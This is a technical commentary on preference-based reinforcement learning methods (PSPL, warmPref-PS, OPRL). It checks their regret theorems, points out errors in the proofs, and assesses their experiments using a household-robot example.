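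| Owner prefers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Three rooms | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

PSPL compares two policies that could each be the best one, rather than searching for the most informative question, so few of its questions involve behaviour that already looks bad. But the two draws will be the same candidate with probability 0.39, and the robot will then run the same policy twice. In this example the two trajectories would be identical and the answer would provide no information. If C reached 0.95, this would happen in at least 90% of episodes. Top-Two Thompson Sampling, the bandit method that inspired PSPL, avoids the problem by redrawing until the second draw favours a different option. PSPL as published draws both independently. Redrawing would be an easy improvement when outcomes are predictable, but when they depend on chance, two runs of one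 policy can differ enough for a comparison to be useful.

Dueling Posterior Sampling (Novoseller et al., 2020) also runs two trajectories per episode and collects one preference. Its analysis concerns cumulative regret, the reward lost over all episodes, whereas PSPL is evaluated only on its final policy. PSPL also adds the informed prior and the model of the rater's β and λ.

Both methods need a new answer before the next episode, which is hard to arrange with people. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves describe online active learning from preferences as infeasible in practice, because developers collect preferences in fixed batches. An automatic rating model could answer immediately, but the learner would then learn that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

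### Which policy to output

After the last episode, PSPL outputs the best policy for the most probable reward parameter and transition probabilities. This is simple, but that policy doesn't always have the highest expected reward. Suppose the owner preferred three rooms in the comparison above. A is now the most probable candidate, so PSPL would output the policy of cleaning three rooms, which has an expected reward of 2.75. Doing two of each has an expected reward of 2.83, because it does well under C and tolerably under A and B.

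If the environment is known and the reward is linear, the learner can find the policy with the highest expected reward by planning for the mean of θ. If the environment is also uncertain, the learner has to average each policy's value over many joint draws of θ and the transition probabilities. To protect against bad outcomes, it can instead maximise the average over the worst cases, as UA-PbRL does.

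After the last episode, the practical version of PSPL, which draws its samples from the bootstrapped loss, draws one more perturbed sample and outputs the policy for that sample rather than for the most probable parameters. The proof of the regret theorem also concerns a policy planned for a random draw. A random draw is useful for exploring but is a strange way to make a final choice. After the owner chose three rooms, a random draw would be B with probability 0.08, and the robot would then only water plants. Averaging over many samples takes more planning but no additional answers from the rater.

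### PSPL's regret theorem

Let K be the number of online episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and J the number of actions. Agnihotri and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁ for any δ₁ below one third,

simple regret ≤ √( 20 δ₂ S² J H³ ln(2KSJ/δ₁) / [2K(1 + L) − L] )

where L = ln(SJH/δ₁). With the stored data held fixed, the bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and it grows with the number of states and the length of the episode.

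The stored data enter only through δ₂, an upper limit on the probability that a policy built from the stored labels fails to be the best one:

δ₂ = 2 exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4)

N is the number of stored pairs, and γ is a limit on the rater's error rate, from the paper's Lemma 4.3:

γ = exp(−βbt − βΔ) + 1/N, with t = √(2 ln(2√d N)) / λ

Here Δ is the smallest true reward gap in any stored pair, b limits the size of the features, and d is the number of weights. In the proof, t is a limit on the rater's error about any single weight, and the probability that some error exceeds t is at most 1/N. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the bound converges to zero exponentially as N grows and the rater approaches an expert.

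The result looks too good when numbers are put in. The bound on simple regret is below 10⁻⁴⁰ after a single online episode with six states, two actions, 20-step episodes, δ₁ = 0.1, 1,000 stored pairs, β = 5, λ = 50, b = 1, Δ = 0.5 and d = 4. If the stored data are useless (δ₂ = 1), the bound is still about 90 after 1,000 episodes, although no policy can lose more than 20 when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

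### Checking the proof

The checks below are our own, and each is short enough to repeat by hand. They begin with the sign of the term containing t in γ. The line of the proof just before that term appears is

Pr(error) ≤ 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(βb‖ϑ − θ‖ − β · gap))

where ‖ϑ − θ‖ is the rater's largest error about any single weight. Replacing this error with t and the gap with Δ gives

Pr(error) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ − βbt)) ≤ exp(βbt − βΔ)

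The term in t should therefore be positive, but in the published lemma it is negative. With the same values of β, b, Δ, d and N as before, the two versions of γ are:

| Rater's λ | Published bound on error | Redone bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rater knows θ exactly | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.002 | above 1 |

In the published version, a rater who knows less about the reward appears to make fewer errors. In the redone version, the bound rises as λ falls, and at λ = 5 it exceeds one, so it no longer restricts the error rate.

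We can also test the published figures directly. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 5, a rater who knows θ exactly picks the worse trajectory 7.6% of the time when the gap is 0.5. A rater with λ = 50 perceives almost the same gap, so their error rate must also be close to 7.6%, which is above the published limit of 5.6%.

Correcting the sign doesn't fix the lemma, because the lemma wrongly defines an error as choosing the trajectory that scores lower in the rater's own view. A housemate who wrongly believes the owner hates plants, and answers every question accordingly, makes no errors by this definition. The later steps of the proof instead treat γ as the chance of preferring a trajectory that is truly worse, which is a different quantity whenever λ is finite.

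The next problem is in δ₂. The proof counts the preferred trajectories that pass through a state at a given step and subtracts the number of rejected ones that do. If this net count is at least N(1 − γ)/2, the proof classifies the state as one that the best policy visits. The classification is wrong if the count falls below the threshold for a state on the best policy's path or reaches it for a state off the path.

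For both mistakes, the proof uses the same binomial distribution, with 2N trials and success probability 1 − γ, and the same upper bound, exp(−N(1 + γ)²). With 1,000 pairs, this bound is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. But the two probabilities can't both be that small, because a binomial count must fall on one side of the threshold or the other, so they must add up to about one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that such a count is far from its mean, gives exp(−N(1 − 3γ)²/4) for the first mistake if γ is less than one third. When γ is small, this is still tiny, but the second probability is then close to one, so states off the path would need a different distribution and a separate argument.

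A simple case shows that even this repair would not be enough. Suppose that the robot starts every episode at its charger. All N preferred trajectories and all N rejected ones are there at the first step, so the net count is exactly zero for any dataset. It can never reach the threshold, although the best policy certainly visits the charger. The rule in the proof then picks a first action at random from those that won no more often than they lost, which rules out the actions that the labels favour. (PSPL itself never uses this rule, which exists only for the analysis.)

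The proof of the 1/√K rate has a separate gap. To bound the regret of the final policy, the proof compares the policy's value under the sampled parameters with its value under the true ones. At each step, both the rewards and the transition probabilities differ, but the proof keeps only the difference in transition probabilities. If the learner already knew the transition probabilities perfectly, the remaining term would be zero, and a learner that knew nothing about the reward would appear to have no regret. The 1/√K rate therefore describes how fast the learner learns the transition probabilities and leaves out what it still has to learn about θ.

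This omission helps to explain how the bound can vanish when λ is fixed, even though a rater's misconception affects every label they give. Suppose the true reward for watering a plant is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, and the robot must choose between watering one plant and watering none. At λ = 2, the rater has a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong. However many labels the learner collects, it will choose wrongly 16% of the time, so its simple regret stays at 0.08. At λ = 5, the regret stays at 0.003. For both values of λ, the published bound goes to zero as either N or K grows.

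Even with a perfectly informed rater, the bound improves exponentially with N only if Δ stays fixed, and a larger dataset will usually contain a closer pair. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 gaps is typically about 0.001. With β = 5, γ is then 0.996 and δ₂ is almost exactly one, so the stored labels do not improve the bound.

Several of the paper's qualitative claims still hold without the theorem. Labels from more deliberate or more knowledgeable raters should still lead to better policies, and more labels help on average, up to the limit that λ sets. The claims that no longer hold are the exponential rate in N, the 1/√K rate as a guarantee about an unknown reward, and convergence to the best policy with a mistaken rater. These failures come from faults in the proof and aren't evidence that PSPL performs badly. The algorithm's basic idea of sampling from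 a posterior doesn't depend on these claims.

### How PSPL performed

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the bootstrapped version in two standard simulations where a learner does poorly if it stops exploring too early. In RiverSwim, an agent has to swim against a current to reach a large reward, but can easily get a small one by going the other way. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

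They varied N, β and λ separately and averaged over five runs. Regret fell substantially as each increased. Larger datasets helped even with β = 5, which they call a "mediocre" expert. The result for λ agrees with the redone lemma and contradicts the published formula, in which a less knowledgeable rater produces a smaller error bound. These comparisons are the paper's clearest evidence that stored preferences help, because they all use PSPL and change only the data.

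In the main comparison, PSPL had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling, whose reward and transition models were initialised with the stored data. It also had lower regret than Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had not specified how to include stored data, so this algorithm received none, and its higher regret could be due to the missing data rather than a worse method.

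PSPL also beat DPO and IPO, two offline methods that fit a policy directly to stored labels. Only PSPL could collect new labels, so the comparison mostly shows that new labels are useful.

The paper reports these results as plots, with shading for one standard deviation, and gives no table of final regrets. Readers can see how the methods rank but can't easily work out how large an improvement is or how certain it is with only five runs.

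Three further tests gave PSPL a wrong model of the rater:

- A greedy rater always chose the trajectory with the higher score in the rater's own view, although PSPL expected random errors.
- The true λ was 1,000, but PSPL assumed another value.
- The true β was 10, but PSPL assumed another value.

PSPL still beat the other algorithms in each test, although its advantage shrank as the assumed β or λ moved further from the truth. These results are encouraging, but two of the three tests are easy. A greedy rater's labels are more consistent than PSPL assumes. A rater with λ = 1,000 is hardly mistaken about the reward, so assuming a lower λ only makes the learner too cautious. It is more dangerous to assume λ = 1,000 for a rater whose true value is 2, because the learner becomes confident in the rater's mistaken view of the reward. Testing that case would be much more informative about how PSPL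 handles stored labels from real people.

### Image generation

The last experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between two images made from the same prompt. The generator makes each image by starting with random noise and removing it in 50 steps, so Agnihotri and colleagues treated those steps as a trajectory. They built the prior from 50,000 stored preferences and ran 100,000 online episodes for each cluster of similar prompts.

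Each step had three features: how well the finished image matched the prompt, how much noise the policy predicted, and how far the process had progressed. Every trajectory has the same 50 steps, so the third feature's total never differs between trajectories, and preferences provide no information about its weight. This leaves the linear reward with only two useful features, so it can't represent a taste for warm colours, for example, unless that taste is correlated with one of them.

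The paper's sample images from PSPL had higher final rewards than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling, over five runs. Training times were similar, at 3.7 and 3.5 hours. The reward was a weighted average of two automatic scores, with 70% from a model of human image preferences and 30% from a model of visual appeal.

The online preferences came from a simulated rater with unlimited β and λ that used the same average. PSPL therefore learned from the same scoring formula that was later used to evaluate it. The experiment shows that the approach can run on an image-generation task with a small two-layer network and training images compressed to 128 by 128 pixels, but not that people would prefer the images. It also can't isolate the benefit of the informed prior, because each cluster received twice as many new labels as there were stored ones, and a neural network replaced the linear sampler.

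### Learning from scores instead of more preferences

PSPL collects more of the same kind of feedback from the same rater, so it can't correct the rater's misconceptions. Agnihotri and colleagues' earlier bandit algorithm, warmPref-PS, avoids this problem because its new feedback comes from a different source. It starts Thompson sampling from the informed prior and updates the belief using numerical scores.

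The score is the option's true reward plus normally distributed noise, so it affects the belief about θ directly, while stored labels affect it only through the rater's estimate ϑ. For a single weight with a standard normal starting prior and λ = 2, unlimited labels leave a variance of 0.2. Adding 20 scores with a noise variance of 1, each for an option whose feature value is 1, reduces it to 0.04, and more scores reduce it further. If a company has plenty of labels from the general public and wants to serve one user, a few scores from that user may help more than thousands of extra public labels.

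Unlike PSPL, warmPref-PS is also designed to keep cumulative regret low, so it has to perform well while it learns. This suits a system already serving a user, while PSPL suits a training phase in which nobody depends on the output.

The main simulations used ten options with four features each, 20 stored comparisons and 100 rounds of scores, with β = 10 and λ = 100. Agnihotri and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. They compared warmPref-PS with alternatives that included ordinary posterior sampling without stored data and a version of DPO that they adapted to explore online. With only five stored comparisons from a rater with β = 5, warmPref-PS reduced regret by 25 to 50%. Regret also fell as β, λ or the number of comparisons increased.

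As in the PSPL experiments, the algorithm still did better than the alternatives when the rater was greedy or when it used a wrong value for λ (true value 1,000) or β (true value 10). It also did better than the alternatives when it estimated β from the data, by maximum likelihood or the entropy rule, although it did even better with the true β. All the data were synthetic.

The paper also gives a theorem that bounds the algorithm's cumulative regret using a shortlist of options that won at least one stored comparison or never appeared in one. The bound is tighter if the shortlist is short and probably contains the best option. In the main experimental setting, however, the theorem's formula only limits the shortlist to at most ten options, which is all of them. By our calculation, the bound on regret over 100 rounds is about 60, compared with 48 from the same kind of bound with no shortlist.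 β would have to be at least about 25 for the formula to give a smaller limit on the shortlist. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the improvement in the simulations, though that improvement is still evidence for the method.

### Choosing which stored pairs to label

Sometimes the learner can't run new trajectories, because the robot is expensive or a mistake would be dangerous. It may still have many stored trajectories that nobody has compared. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use uncertainty about the reward to choose which of these to show the rater. Their method, OPRL, searches random pairs of trajectory segments for the most useful comparison, asks the rater to make it, retrains the reward model and repeats. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then computes a policy using only the stored data and the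 learned reward.

They compared two measures of a question's usefulness. The first is disagreement. If a fraction p of the sampled reward models favours the first segment, disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the models are evenly split. The second is information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

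where H is the entropy of the answer, in bits. Disagreement ignores how sure each model is. Suppose that the robot has its informed prior from the running example and considers a pair with a feature difference of (1, −2). A favours the first segment, and B and C the second, so p is 0.235 and disagreement is 0.18. The information gain is 0.16 bits, because the gaps are small and the owner's answer will be noisy. Another pair, with a feature difference of (4, −8), has the same disagreement but an information gain of 0.7 bits. Information gain should therefore be the better measure when the model of the rater is accurate.

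In the experiments, disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks nevertheless did best in three of the five main tasks. In this table, 100 is the score of a policy trained with the true reward and 0 is that of a random policy:

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
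| Simulated running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Ensemble disagreement did worse than random questions in the traffic task, although Shin and colleagues write that it outperformed them in all five tasks. The scores are averages of only three runs, and the kitchen score of 158.8 is less impressive because the policy trained with the true reward scored only 0.3 before rescaling. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network and takes less computation, often did worse than random questions, so choosing questions using poor uncertainty estimates can be worse than choosing them at random.

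Shin and colleagues simulated these labels from the true reward, without errors. They also ran a pilot study in which six people taught an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. The agent trained using ensemble disagreement scored 122.6 before rescaling, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 44.8 for a random policy. All six people also taught an agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no stored trajectory contained a complete circuit. The algorithm chose from 100 random questions that each person had already answered, so the pilot did not measure how much effort the algorithm would have saved.

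Their most useful result for testing an informed prior may be that many offline benchmarks are poor tests of a learned reward. They replaced every reward in 17 standard offline tasks with zero or a constant. In 12 of the tasks, the better of these useless rewards, or a random policy, performed within 20% of the true reward on their scale. In one simulated hopping task, a constant reward led to a score of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true one. An offline algorithm can do well just by imitating stored behaviour that is already good, so a good final policy is not necessarily evidence of a good reward. Tasks with random or varied stored behaviour are a better test.

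A learner with an informed prior can use OPRL's approach by sampling θ from ν₁ instead of using the ensemble. However, it can only ask about pairs of stored trajectories. If none of them includes breaking a vase, the learner can't ask for a comparison that involves it, even if the samples disagree strongly about vases.
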